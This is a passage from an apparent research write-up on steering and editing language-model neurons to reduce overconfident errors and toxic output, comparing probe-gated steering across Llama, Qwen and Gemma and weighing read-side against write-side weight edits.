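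| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Gain on uncertain errors kept with the probe | Correct answers with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 | 65% | +2 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 | 84% | +0.8 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +0.8 | 95% | +0.6 |

All columns except the share kept show the rise in abstentions in percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the chosen direction.

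Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand that gating with the probe should keep at least 80 percent of ungated steering's gain on uncertain errors and lose at most half as many correct answers. Only Qwen met both criteria. The probe missed too many uncertain errors in Llama, and there was almost no loss to prevent in Gemma, where ungated steering lost 5 of 644 correct answers and gated steering lost 4.

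The probe worked better than the pass mark suggests. Steering every question more weakly also protects correct answers, but at an equal loss of correct answers, the probe produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than weaker steering did in all three models: 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. A simpler detector, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, passed the original test in Llama but failed it in Qwen and Gemma.

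Steering every question barely changed the confident errors, so no detector for choosing when to steer would have fixed them. In Gemma, steering turned only about 70 of 904 errors (576 confident and 328 uncertain) into abstentions. Steering also didn't help the models find the right answer. Where at least one sample had been correct, it corrected 3 to 11 percent of the main answers, roughly as many as a random direction did. Making a model less overconfident on these questions would need a different change to what it writes.

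Conditional steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so someone with access to them can run the model without the steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to steering for this reason. Further training may also shift the residual stream, as DPO did in GPT-2, so the detector, threshold and steering vector would all need retesting.

### Which side, and when neither is enough

A write-side edit is easiest to justify when an output is unwanted in every context and nobody can list everything that triggers it. A value edit applies even to texts its designer never considered, but it also changes some appropriate output, as with the question about aspirin, so it suits slurs better than confident medical statements.

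A read-side edit makes more sense when the same output is right in some contexts and wrong in others. It handles the texts the designer used to place the boundary between those contexts, but it typically fails by leaving the neuron's output unedited on harmful texts that fall on the wrong side of that boundary. If missing a harmful text is much worse than unnecessarily changing the output on a harmless one, that is a reason to prefer a write-side edit even when context matters.

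ProFS and PISCES show that write-side edits can reduce unwanted output with limited damage. These results don't show that the write side is better, because the main comparisons were with fine-tuning, other weight editors and methods applied during generation, not with edits to the keys of the same neurons. If the model will be trained further, the formula for a neuron gives no clear reason to favour either side, because a key edit leaves the old value vector in the weights and a value edit leaves the old key.

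If a behaviour is distributed over many components, as toxicity was in Llama and Gemma, editing a few of them on either the read or the write side won't stop it. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers with ProFS. When they extended the edit from layer 11 upwards in GPT-2, each further layer reduced toxic tokens a little more, and the effects of editing single layers nearly added up to the effect of editing them together. Editing enough components to stop such a behaviour also creates more chances to damage something else.

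Training can adjust many weights at once, and Ruscio and Thompson's results with restricted adapters suggest that training output matrices alone may be enough, though the two researchers measured loss, not harm. Another way to limit damage is to choose which weights to protect by their importance instead of their side. In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-chat to make harmful answers less likely. Training only the MLP layers gave better safety and accuracy than training everything or only the other layers. They then scored the MLP weights by their importance for ordinary instructions and froze the top 80 percent, which could include weights on either side of a neuron. When they trained only layers 8 to 12, resistance to adversarial prompts improved more than fourfold, while average accuracy fell by about 0.15 percent.
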